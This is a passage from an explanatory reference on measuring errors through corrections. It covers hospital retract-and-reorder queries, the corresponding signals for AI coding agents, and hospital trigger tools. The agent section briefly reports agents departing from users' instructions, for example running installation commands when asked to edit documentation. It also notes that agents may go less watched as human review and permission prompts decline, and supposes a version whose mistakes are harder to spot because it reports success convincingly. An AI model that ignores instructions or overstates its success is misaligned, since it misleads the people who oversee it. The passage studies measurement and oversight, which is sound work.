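Only 11,537 of the cancelled orders (3.0%) fitted the wrong-patient pattern. For another 112,114 (29.0%), the clinician placed the order again for the same patient with some detail changed. These included 20,153 changes to the dose of a drug, 12,353 to how often the patient should take it and 5,556 to the route, such as from a tablet to an injection. The remaining 68% were orders that clinicians replaced with a different drug or test, mistaken orders they never re-entered, and cancellations that did not involve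 an error.

Adelman's project tested several of these variants by telephone, allowing up to 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 minutes for the new order. The team refined and tested the queries in the Allscripts record system, then tested them in Epic, the system its hospitals were moving to.

| Detail that changed | Confirmed in Allscripts | PPV | Confirmed in Epic | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
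| Dose | 214 of 279 | 76.7% | 156 of 209 | 74.6% |
| Frequency | 103 of 118 | 87.3% | 160 of 198 | 80.8% |
| Route | 92 of 108 | 85.2% | 104 of 130 | 80.0% |
| Regular or "as needed" | 40 of 51 | 78.4% | not yet tested | |

All three PPVs that the team measured in both systems were lower in Epic than in Allscripts, and the one for wrong doses fell just below the project's target of 75%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. But some decline would not be surprising, because the team had adjusted the queries to remove the false alarms it saw in Allscripts, and Epic may produce different ones.

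The adjustments show how much local knowledge a good query needs. If a clinician cancels one order of 40 mg and enters two of 20 mg, the total dose is the same, so the wrong-dose query excludes the change. The size of a change also matters. A switch from 29 units of insulin to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy had in stock, while a switch from 3 units to 30 probably corrects a serious error.

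The project also tested a simpler query that flagged every order cancelled within 30 minutes, whether or not the clinician placed a new one. Interviews confirmed an error in 260 of 344 cases, or 75.6%. At a similar rate, about 290,000 of the quick cancellations in 2018 would have been errors. The wrong-patient and changed-detail patterns together account for fewer than 124,000 events, so they probably miss more than half of the errors that clinicians notice and cancel within half an hour. Unlike the simpler query, though, they show what kind of error occurred.

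### How much time to allow

A longer time limit captures more events, but the extra ones may be less reliable. Spector and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with the wrong-frequency variant. They estimated the PPV at each limit from interviews and counted the events in 6.2 million orders. In every row below, the limit for the new order is 10 minutes. The last column shows the sample size that a simulated trial of a safeguard would need with these events as its outcome.

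| Minutes allowed for cancelling | Confirmed in interviews | PPV | Events in 6.2 million orders | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 of 89 | 88% | 6,184 | 125,896 |
| 10 | 98 of 116 | 84% | 8,560 | 98,958 |
| 20 | 127 of 148 | 86% | 11,568 | 70,616 |
| 30 | 130 of 151 | 86% | 13,186 | 61,472 |

Extending the limit from 5 minutes to 30 more than doubles the number of events, hardly changes the PPV, and halves the sample a trial would need. The researchers therefore chose 30 minutes. The sample sizes assume that orders are independent, but one clinician's orders resemble each other, so a trial that assigns clinicians to groups would need a larger sample than the table shows.

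The same extension works badly for wrong-patient orders. When Adelman's project retested that measure, interviews confirmed 188 of 245 events in which the clinician cancelled within 10 minutes, a PPV of 76.7%. With a 30-minute limit, they confirmed 212 of 329, or 64.4%. The extra 20 minutes added 84 events, of which only 24 (29%) were wrong-patient orders. For wrong frequencies, the longer limit added 62 events, of which 52 (84%) were real errors.

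This is probably because people discover the two kinds of error in different ways. Adelman's project found that 97% of confirmed wrong-patient errors were failures of execution, such as clicking on the wrong name. A clinician can spot such a slip immediately by looking at the screen again. Most wrong-frequency errors were failures of planning, such as forgetting to adjust a prescription for a patient's weight or test results. Because the clinician had ordered what they intended, pharmacists or other colleagues often had to point out the problem, which takes longer. A time limit that works for one kind of error may therefore not work for another.

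### What the interviews revealed about causes

Spector and colleagues report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders and clicks on an adjacent name for only 10.6%, based on calls to clinicians shortly after the errors. A typical case might be a doctor who turns away from the screen to answer a nurse's question and, on returning, continues with the wrong chart open. Earlier explanations relied on focus groups and surveys, which had suggested that clinicians were accidentally clicking on the name next to the one they wanted.

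The distinction affects which remedy a hospital should choose. Adding space between names on a list would address about a tenth of these errors. Checking the patient's identity just before the clinician signs the order could also catch errors that follow an interruption.

Still, the percentages come from clinicians' own explanations, and an interruption is less embarrassing to admit than carelessness. The percentages also cover only errors the clinicians noticed. Someone who has just been interrupted may be more likely to recheck the patient's name than someone who clicked on the wrong line and kept working. If so, interruptions would account for a smaller share of unnoticed errors.

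### Using the count to test safeguards

In the second part of their 2013 study, Adelman and colleagues used the query in a randomised trial of two safeguards, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert that asked them to verify the patient's identity, another had to re-enter identifying information, and the third ordered as usual. Compared with ordering as usual, the alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entering the information reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71).

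A much larger trial found no evidence that limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time reduces wrong-patient orders. Many record systems let clinicians keep several records open, which is commonly believed to cause these errors, and US federal guidance had recommended showing only one. Between 2015 and 2017, Adelman and another team randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to a limit of either one open record or four. The clinicians placed 12.1 million orders. There were 90.7 wrong-patient events per 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference well within the range of chance (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.90 to 1.20).

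Spector and colleagues present this as a case where the measure produced evidence against a national recommendation based on expert opinion. The trial leaves some room for doubt, because clinicians who were allowed to open four records completed 66% of their sessions with only one open, so the two groups worked more similarly than the design intended. The result is good evidence that imposing a limit on clinicians like these does not help much, but weaker evidence on whether it is risky for a clinician to have four records open.

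Other studies have used the measure without randomly assigning clinicians. Many hospitals gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl", which made babies easy to confuse. According to the National Quality Forum, wrong-patient events in neonatal intensive care fell after hospitals switched to names that included the mother's first name, such as "Judysgirl". The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited this research when it began requiring distinct names for newborns in 2019. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that the odds of an event in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included a photograph of the patient. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and circumstances, but children with photographs may have differed from the others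 in ways the records did not show.

### How false alarms shrink a measured effect

False alarms make a successful safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose the query has a PPV of 76% and flags 1,000 events in a group of clinicians without the safeguard. Of these, 760 are real errors and 240 are false alarms. In a second group of the same size, the safeguard cuts real errors in half, to 380. The 240 false alarms remain, because specialists still go from patient to patient ordering intravenous feeding. The query therefore flags 620 events in the second group, a drop of only 38%.

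| | Real errors | False alarms | Events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |
| With safeguard | 380 | 240 | 620 |
| Reduction | 50% | 0% | 38% |

A trial that counts flagged events would measure a 38% reduction, even though the safeguard prevented half of the errors. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the measured reduction equals the true reduction multiplied by the PPV in the group without the safeguard. False alarms also add random variation, so the trial would need about 40% more orders to detect the effect with the same confidence.

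Reversing the formula, by dividing a measured reduction by the PPV of 0.762, gives an estimate of the true reduction in the published trials. The 40% reduction from re-entering the patient's identity would correspond to a true reduction of about 52%. In the trial of open records, the most favourable end of the interval was a 10% reduction in events, or about 13% fewer errors, so false alarms are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the one-record limit. Both calculations assume that the PPV from the 2010 interviews applied during the trials and that the safeguards did not change the number of false alarms.

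In the example, the safeguard also lowers the PPV to 61%, because 380 of the 620 remaining events are real errors. A hospital that kept multiplying its count by 0.76 would estimate 471 errors when there were 380. The better a safeguard works, the more important it is to check a new sample of events afterwards.

### What the query cannot see

The query counts a wrong-patient order only if the clinician who placed it notices the mistake, cancels the order in time and then enters it for the right patient. It therefore misses errors that reach the patient, errors that the clinician discovers after an hour, and errors that a supervisor cancels for a trainee. Spector and colleagues suggest a future version to detect orders that a different clinician cancels.

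Clinicians also catch some mistakes before signing the order, which leaves no cancellation for the query to find. Lambert's project measured these with a related method called abandon-and-reorder, which identifies orders that a clinician starts, drops before signing and then starts again for another patient. It used both methods to study an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered certain drugs for a patient whose record listed no condition those drugs would treat. After the alert was introduced, wrong-patient abandonments rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders, while wrong-patient retract-and-reorder events did not change significantly.

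Lambert had expected the alert to increase the number of errors clinicians caught, so the researchers in that study hoped for a rise. Adelman and colleagues treated a fall as success in the identity-check trial. Both readings can be correct, because the number of events depends on how many errors clinicians make and what share they notice in time. A safeguard that prevents errors lowers the count, and one that helps clinicians notice errors after signing raises it. The count could also fall because a safeguard made clinicians less careful about checking their orders afterwards. That is an unlikely explanation for a drop as large as 40%, but the log alone is not enough to rule it out.

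Nobody knows the query's sensitivity, because measuring it would require finding the errors that nobody corrected. If uncorrected errors were as common as those in the 2009 estimate, reviewers would have to check about 1,700 orders to come across one, and they might not recognise it, because a routine blood test ordered for the wrong patient looks much like a correct order.

Adelman reports that clinicians caught 93% of their own confirmed wrong-patient errors without a prompt from anyone else. But the query selects orders that the same clinician cancelled quickly, where self-correction is most likely. The 93% therefore does not show that clinicians catch nearly all of their wrong-patient orders.

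### Whether the results hold in other hospitals

The PPV has been fairly stable where researchers have checked it. Adelman and colleagues obtained the original 76.2% at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, and in a later project Adelman obtained 76.7% in a different health system with different software. The National Quality Forum reports values from 76.2% to 81.2% across three health systems. However, Garrod and colleagues cite an emergency-department study with a PPV of 66.7% and an interval of 54.7% to 78.5%. The interval is wide enough that the true value there could match Montefiore's. But if it was 66.7%, using Montefiore's figure there would overestimate the number of errors by 14%.

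PPV can differ between hospitals even if their clinicians behave the same way. For example, a hospital with many specialist feeding rounds will have more false alarms. A hospital that wants to know its own number of errors can check a few hundred events by telephone, which is a modest amount of work.

Comparing hospitals is even harder. The National Quality Forum lists rates between 64 and 163 events per 100,000 orders at six hospitals and health systems. Suppose clinicians at each of two hospitals make 100 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, but catch 80 of them at the first hospital and only 40 at the second. The first hospital is safer for patients, yet its event rate is twice as high. One of the Forum's reviewers doubted that comparisons would be meaningful, because each hospital's record system may have different weaknesses. Another said the link to errors that reach patients was unclear,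 because the recorded events are by definition errors that people caught.

The Forum rated the measure's reliability as high and its validity as moderate. Reliability here means that the query gives consistent results. The developers ran it three times on the same data, and it returned the same events each time, as a fixed rule should. This consistency is useful for tracking one hospital over time, but it does not show how many errors the rule misses.

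The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Garrod and colleagues found 15 papers on automated searches for wrong-patient orders up to November 2021, nine of which used retract-and-reorder. All 15 came from the United States, and one researcher was an author of five of them. The range has since widened a little. Rzewnicki and colleagues worked at a hospital system in Atlanta, and Devin (2022), in *Prescribing errors in electronic health records*, describes a version adapted for an Irish maternity hospital that uses interviews with prescribers to check the flagged orders.

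Garrod and colleagues also compare retract-and-reorder with a search that relies on clinicians to label their own mistakes. Some record systems let a clinician "void" an order, which marks it as an error, and choose a reason. In two studies, 78% and 93% of voided drug orders were errors of some kind. But in an earlier study, clinicians who chose "wrong patient" as the reason were right only about 48% of the time. Voiding also has some of the same problems as voluntary reporting, because a clinician who does not want to admit a mistake can cancel the order in the ordinary way. Retract-and-reorder avoids these problems because the clinician has to correct the order anyway and does not have to label it as an error.

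Neither search shows how clinicians notice their mistakes. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on this, apart from accounts of clinicians rereading an order after signing it or hearing from a nurse that it did not fit the patient's condition. Better evidence would help hospitals judge whether a drop in events comes from fewer errors or less checking.

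## Interruptions, undos and reverts as signs of agent error

Users of AI agents also correct mistakes without reporting them. A user can stop a coding agent that is about to change files in the wrong folder, or remove code found to be faulty a week later. Both corrections leave traces that researchers can count, as a cancelled order does in a hospital. Most published counts come from coding agents, and these products and their code repositories can record at least five kinds of correction.

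| Correction | What happened | A common reason other than error |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The user stopped the agent partway through its work | The user wanted to add information |
| Rejected action | The user refused a step that the agent asked permission to take | The user preferred to do that step by hand |
| Rewind | The user restored the files to an earlier checkpoint | The user wanted to try another approach |
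| Reverted code | A later change removed code that the project had accepted | The project's plans changed |
| Agent's own undo | The agent reversed one of its own steps | The agent was trying out several solutions |

### Why people interrupt

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on the share of Claude Code turns that people interrupt. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without asking permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

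Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be better at spotting problems, or may set harder tasks. Only the last of these explanations would mean that the agent makes more errors for experienced users.

Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Less often, the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

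Only the 32% group clearly includes agent errors, and it also includes cases where users had forgotten to mention something. If that share applied equally to new and experienced users, such interruptions would make up 1.6% of new users' turns and 2.9% of experienced users' turns, far below the overall interruption rates. Anthropic's staff also could not check the labels against customers' sessions because of privacy limits.

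The timing of interruptions is another reason to doubt that they all mark errors. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and ask to begin work, although such steps made up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. These users interrupted before the agent had changed any code.

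Other interruptions are much stronger evidence of error. In one session from the same collection, a user asked the agent to update a documentation file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The repeated request suggests an error far more strongly than the interruption alone. Some products record too little detail to distinguish interruptions like this one from others. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses usage data from Claude Code, states that its data cannot separate an interruption from a user adding context.

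### Objections in the conversation

Users object more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of this pushback is probably ordinary steering, such as asking for a slight change after seeing a first version.

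Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to separate real breakdowns from steering. They had a language model read 20,574 coding sessions and list every case in which a developer's objection showed that the agent had departed from the developer's instructions or intentions. The model listed 29,896 cases. A second pass checked each one against the quoted evidence and kept 16,118 (53.9%). Two experts then reviewed 200 of the cases it kept and judged 93% genuine.

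The first pass made two main kinds of mistake. It flagged behaviour that the model rated as poor even though the developer had not complained, and it attributed failures to the agent when their cause lay outside the log. A company that counted first-pass flags would have reported almost twice as many breakdowns as the evidence supported.

In about 90% of the confirmed cases, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, and only 11 cases involved damage that was hard to reverse. But this collection leaves out errors that the developer fixed silently, for example by clicking an undo button or editing the code by hand. Tang and colleagues warn that these omissions are uneven, since a developer is more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug.

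### How often projects undo or repair agents' code

Corrections can also come after a project has accepted the code. Programmers usually propose a set of changes as a pull request, which the project merges if it accepts them. Each saved change is a commit, and a revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Open-source projects keep this history public, so researchers can compare agents with people working on the same projects.

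In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. He searched later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that indicated a revert. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) calculated revert rates for individual commits, using an archive of more than 180 million code repositories.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs. For each change, they found every pull request labelled as a fix that touched one of the same files within the next 30 days. They then used a language model, which they checked against human reviewers, to judge whether each fix repaired that change. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories over about a year.

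| Study | What counts as a correction | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Revert message on the main file within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) of pull requests | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert of a commit | 0.17% (Aider) to 1.38% (OpenHands) of commits | 0.90% to 1.6%, depending on the projects |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% of pull requests | 2.3% |
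| Xia and Miller | Later corrective change to a line | 46% higher rate than for people | |

Revert rates depend heavily on how a study defines a correction. Claude Code's revert rate is 10.5% in Kraishan's study and 1.1% in Khosravani and Mockus's, partly because a pull request can contain many commits. Kraishan's search may also count reverts of someone else's change to the same file, and miss cases where developers rewrite faulty code without calling it a revert. Comparisons with people in the same study are safer, and neither study found that Claude Code's changes were reverted significantly more often than people's.

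In the repair study's full sample of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself. About four in five of the initial flags were therefore false positives, compared with about one in four for wrong-patient orders in hospitals. The 4.5% is probably too low, because the search misses repairs made in other files or after 30 days.

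Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller also found that a larger share of the changes to agents' code were corrective, although later changes replaced agents' and people's code at similar overall rates.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how easily such comparisons can mislead. They analysed 854,139 lines of code in many ways to see whether developers changed agents' code sooner than people's. For the agent Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers did, when the researchers treated each line as independent evidence. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no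 more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

Rejected pull requests are even weaker evidence of agent error. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and attributed 17.3% of the rejections to long inactivity and 5.9% to the fix being replaced by another change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent.

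Kraishan and Takerngsaksiri et al. examined pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The rates they report describe agents that most users have since replaced, but the lessons about definitions still apply.

### A reverse-and-redo rule for agents

A correction is better evidence of an error when it also shows what should have happened. The hospital rule gets this information from the second order, and agent logs could provide it too. The following version, called reverse-and-redo, is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. An event has three steps:

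1. The agent completes an action that changes something outside its temporary workspace.
2. The user or the agent reverses that action within 30 minutes.
3. Within another 10 minutes, the user or the agent carries out the same kind of action with one element changed.

| Element changed | First action | Reversal | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Shares a budget with the wrong Maria | Withdraws access | Shares it with the right Maria |
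| File | Deletes this year's invoices | Restores them | Deletes last year's |
| Amount | Sets a discount of 50% | Restores the old price | Sets a discount of 5% |
| Environment | Changes a setting on the live website | Changes it back | Changes it on the test site |

The log should record whether the user reversed the agent's action directly, the agent reversed it after the user objected, or the agent reversed it unprompted. The first two would form the main count. Unprompted reversals need a separate count because many will be ordinary trial and error. Reversals by a colleague should not count at first, as in the hospital rule.

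The 30-minute time limit is a starting point borrowed from the hospital searches for wrong doses and frequencies. A user who leaves an agent working overnight may not discover a mistake until morning, so if the agent was working unattended, the 30 minutes should start when the user returns. Researchers could then test limits from five minutes to a day to find the point at which the extra events captured by a longer limit are no longer mostly errors.

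**Exclusions.** The search should ignore the following:

- retries after an action that failed, because there was nothing to reverse;
- actions in test environments, unless the agent was supposed to be working elsewhere;
- steps that the task itself requires, such as creating a test record and then deleting it;
- cases where the user has the agent repeat the original action within 24 hours, which suggests that it was right after all.

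For a sample of events, the developer would ask the user within six hours what had happened and what they had wanted. Reviewers would then judge the answer and the transcript by the rules used in the hospital studies. They would need to check whether the original request, or a standing rule, already called for the corrected version. If the user had asked for the test site and the agent changed the live one, the agent made an error. Reviewers should separately record ambiguous requests, such as when the user had only asked for "the website". Tang and colleagues traced about 15% of their cases to unclear or incomplete instructions.

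With 200 answers from different users, a positive predictive value of 75% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A developer could get answers most easily from its own staff. It could also ask customers a short question inside the product, but those who reply may not be typical.

The denominator should be the number of similar actions that someone could have reversed. If a search finds 40 deletions of the wrong file among 20,000 reversible deletions, the rate is 0.2%.

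The rule would miss the installation commands that the user in the SWE-chat example stopped, because the agent had not finished and the user had nothing to reverse. A second search could look for an interruption or a rejected action followed by the same request. The errors it finds, which people stopped in time, should be counted separately from completed errors.

### Corrections depend on noticing

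As with hospital orders, the number of corrections depends on the share of errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of turns, and users correct every error they notice. They will make corrections in 5% of turns if they notice half of the errors, and in 9% if they notice 90% of them, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

These are also the interruption rates that Anthropic reports for new and experienced users. Interruptions could therefore nearly double without any change in the agent's error rate. Most interruptions have other causes, though, so the match does not show that users noticing more errors explains the difference.

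People may notice very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where researchers had replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If dangerous requests were equally common throughout a session, the number of refusals would fall by about 70%, and the agent would seem to become safer as the user paid less attention.

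The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is consistent with people reading plans more closely than individual commands.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It replaces most permission requests with an automated check, so users have fewer chances to reject an action. A company that tracks rejected actions would see a drop that month even if its agents made as many errors as before. The check also records the actions it blocks, but a company cannot simply add those to the old count, because the check and the users stop different kinds of actions.

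Anthropic's staff also intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled by Claude's own assessment, so the agent probably improved. Without the success rate, the fall in interventions could equally have meant that staff had stopped watching.

Supervision also tends to be lower on longer tasks. Jellyfish Research classed supervision as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn, which was true of 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. Differences in corrections per turn between short and long tasks would therefore partly reflect how much people were watching.

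The same problem affects comparisons of accepted code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 69.9% of agents' pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. In Kraishan's study, Codex had the lowest revert rate and also the lowest share of pull requests with review records (5.4%). Its revert rate may be low because it writes better code, because it gets easier tasks, or because people look at its code less.

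Less checking can also delay corrections instead of preventing them. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review. Errors that a reviewer would have caught may have turned up later as bugs. A company that counts only corrections made before merging could mistake this delay for an improvement.

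Randomly assigning two versions of an agent to users who don't know which one they have would make the comparison fairer. Both groups should then watch the agent about equally closely, so a difference in corrections would more likely reflect a difference in errors. This would still fail if one version's mistakes were harder to spot, for example because it reported success more convincingly.

### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

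A doctor who cancels her own order knows both what she meant and what she did. With an agent, the user knows the intention and the log records the action, so someone has to compare the two, and users make most of these comparisons. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of their cases. Among these resolved cases, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91% and corrected itself without a complaint in 3%. The study selected cases in which a developer had objected, so the 3% is not a general rate of self-correction.

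Records of who made a repair do not show who noticed the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, for 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests, the same agent product opened both the original pull request and the fix. But a person may have found the bug and told the agent to repair it.

An agent's unprompted reversals are hard to interpret because trial and error can look like a mistake. A coding agent may change one file, run a test, see it fail, restore the file and change another. This resembles a wrong-file error, but it is often a sensible way to find a bug. Clinicians, by contrast, do not order drugs for several patients to see which one works. An agent's reversal after a failed test is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than one after a user's objection.

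A search for reversals would miss errors in actions that can't be reversed. For example, an agent that emails the wrong customer can't take the email back once it has been read, although it might send an apology and then write to the right person. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made by its customers' agents were irreversible. Any reverse-and-redo rate should still come with a separate count of these actions and a review of a sample of them.

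Users may also give up instead of correcting the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for more skilled users. A novice who gives up leaves no correction for the search to find. SWE-chat omits many such sessions because its logging tool saves a session only when the user commits some work. To find errors in abandoned sessions, or in sessions where the user left satisfied with a wrong result, someone has to read records that contain no correction.

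## Trigger tools: screening hospital charts for signs of harm

Hospitals also look for harm that nobody corrected or reported. Reading every chart in full would take far too long, so reviewers first look for triggers, which are signs in the record that an error or harm is more likely to have occurred. One example is a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. A reviewer who sees naloxone on a medication list can check that day's notes to see whether staff had given the patient too much morphine. PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019), another primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that this check would miss overdoses too mild to need naloxone. However, the cases it did find would very likely be preventable harm.

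The Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003, is one of the most widely used versions of this method. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) explains how a hospital should apply it.

### From a random sample to a rate

1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws 10 charts at random from adult patients who have left hospital or died. It chooses patients who left more than 30 days ago, so that reviewers can check whether they had to return.
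2. Two trained reviewers, often nurses, separately search each chart for triggers from a list of 53. These include a blood transfusion, a return to surgery, a fall, very low blood sugar and a dose of an antidote.
3. When reviewers find a trigger, they read only the relevant part of the chart to see whether care harmed the patient. They spend at most 20 minutes on each chart.
4. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a list of events. A physician who has not reviewed the charts goes through the list with them and has the final say.
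5. The team grades the severity of each harm and calculates a rate.

The time limit is meant to protect the random sample. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose short charts, which would have biased the results because patients who suffer harm stay longer. The limit makes long charts manageable, but it also makes reviewers miss more in them. A second reviewer is needed because one person working alone catches only about 75% of the events.

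The severity grades come from a scale that an American council on medication errors developed.

| Grade | Meaning | Counted by the Global Trigger Tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | No |
| B | Error that did not reach the patient | No |
| C | Error that reached the patient without harm | No |
| D | Error that reached the patient and required monitoring or treatment to confirm that it did no harm | No |
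| E | Temporary harm that required treatment | Yes |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | Yes |
| G | Permanent harm | Yes |
| H | Harm that required treatment to keep the patient alive | Yes |
| I | Death | Yes |

Grade A describes precursors, and grades B to D describe near misses. The Global Trigger Tool leaves out all four grades. It counts any physical harm from care, graded E to I, whether or not anyone made an error.

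### One chart, four triggers, two harms

One of the institute's training charts describes a 51-year-old woman who went into hospital for an ovarian cyst. Reviewers usually find four triggers in it: a blood transfusion, a sharp drop in her red blood cells, a surgical complication and a drug for nausea.

The first three triggers point to a large pool of blood under the skin or in the tissue after her operation. This is a grade F event because it kept her in hospital longer. The fourth trigger points to about two days of nausea, which is grade E. One or two bouts that responded to treatment would not have counted. The reviewers count the bleeding without asking whether the surgeon could have prevented it, and they would count it even if the patient had accepted the risk beforehand.

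Suppose the other nine charts in the sample contain two more events, in two different patients, and the ten patients spent 48 days in hospital altogether. The team can then report three rates:

- 4 events ÷ 48 days × 1,000 = 83 events per 1,000 patient-days
- 4 events ÷ 10 admissions × 100 = 40 events per 100 admissions
- 3 patients ÷ 10 admissions = 30% of admissions with at least one event

These invented results are close to what hospitals were finding when Griffin and Resar wrote. But each sample has only ten charts, so the next one might contain no events or eight. Griffin and Resar therefore advise hospitals to collect at least 12 samples before drawing conclusions.

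### Three methods on the same admissions

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared the tool with two cheaper methods. They randomly selected 795 admissions from October 2004 at three large American hospitals with strong safety programmes. For each admission, they applied the Global Trigger Tool, checked for voluntary reports, and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, which automatically search the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge.

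At one of the hospitals, a separate team also reviewed all the available records on the same patients. The researchers could then estimate each method's sensitivity, meaning the share of harmed patients it identified.

| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Events of grades G to I | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 26 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5 | 5.8% |
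| Voluntary reports | 4 | 2 | 0% |

The three counts add up to 393, the total number of events that Classen and colleagues report. Taken literally, this means that no two methods found the same event, and that the trigger tool missed 39 events, including four of the eight linked to a death. That would be surprising for a method with a sensitivity near 95%, which should also have found most of the 35 events in the codes. Perhaps the researchers credited each event to only one method. If so, the table does not show the real overlap, and some of the three counts are too low.

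Reports and codes missed most of the harm. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) found similar results in a large Texas health system, where these two methods would have revealed less than 5% of the harm that began in hospital. In Classen and colleagues' study, a broader set of codes did better, identifying 46.6% of harmed patients at the hospital with the full review, but it also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the patients who had not been harmed.

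The 94.9% figure for the trigger tool's sensitivity is uncertain. All of the researchers had ties to the institute that created the tool, and the institute paid for part of the study. Both the tool and the full review relied on written records, so neither could detect undocumented harm. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) found a lower average sensitivity of 86.6%, but only about one in eight studies of the tool reported any such figures.

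### Harm rates in other hospitals

Classen and colleagues found at least one adverse event in 33.2% of admissions. Older American studies had found adverse events in about 3% to 4%, partly because they used a narrower definition of harm. Classen and colleagues report that Landrigan and colleagues (2010) also found a high rate of harm in North Carolina hospitals, and that the rate had not changed despite notable efforts to make care safer.

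*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) examined a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses used triggers and chart review to find possible adverse events, and physicians confirmed 978 of them. At least one occurred in 23.6% of admissions. About a third of the confirmed events were serious or worse. The physicians judged 22.7% preventable, though PSNet warns that reviewers generally agree only moderately on which events were preventable.

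The 2018 sample had 35 events per 100 admissions, compared with 49 in Classen and colleagues' 2004 sample. The lower rate may reflect safer care, but the hospitals, patients and reviewers also differed, and differences between reviewers alone can produce a gap this large.

### How much reviewers disagree

In *Assessment of adverse events in medical care* (Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2012), five experienced Swedish teams applied the Global Trigger Tool to the same 50 charts. The rates they found ranged from 27 to 100 events per 1,000 patient-days. Together the teams found 42 different events, but 29 of these were found by only one team.

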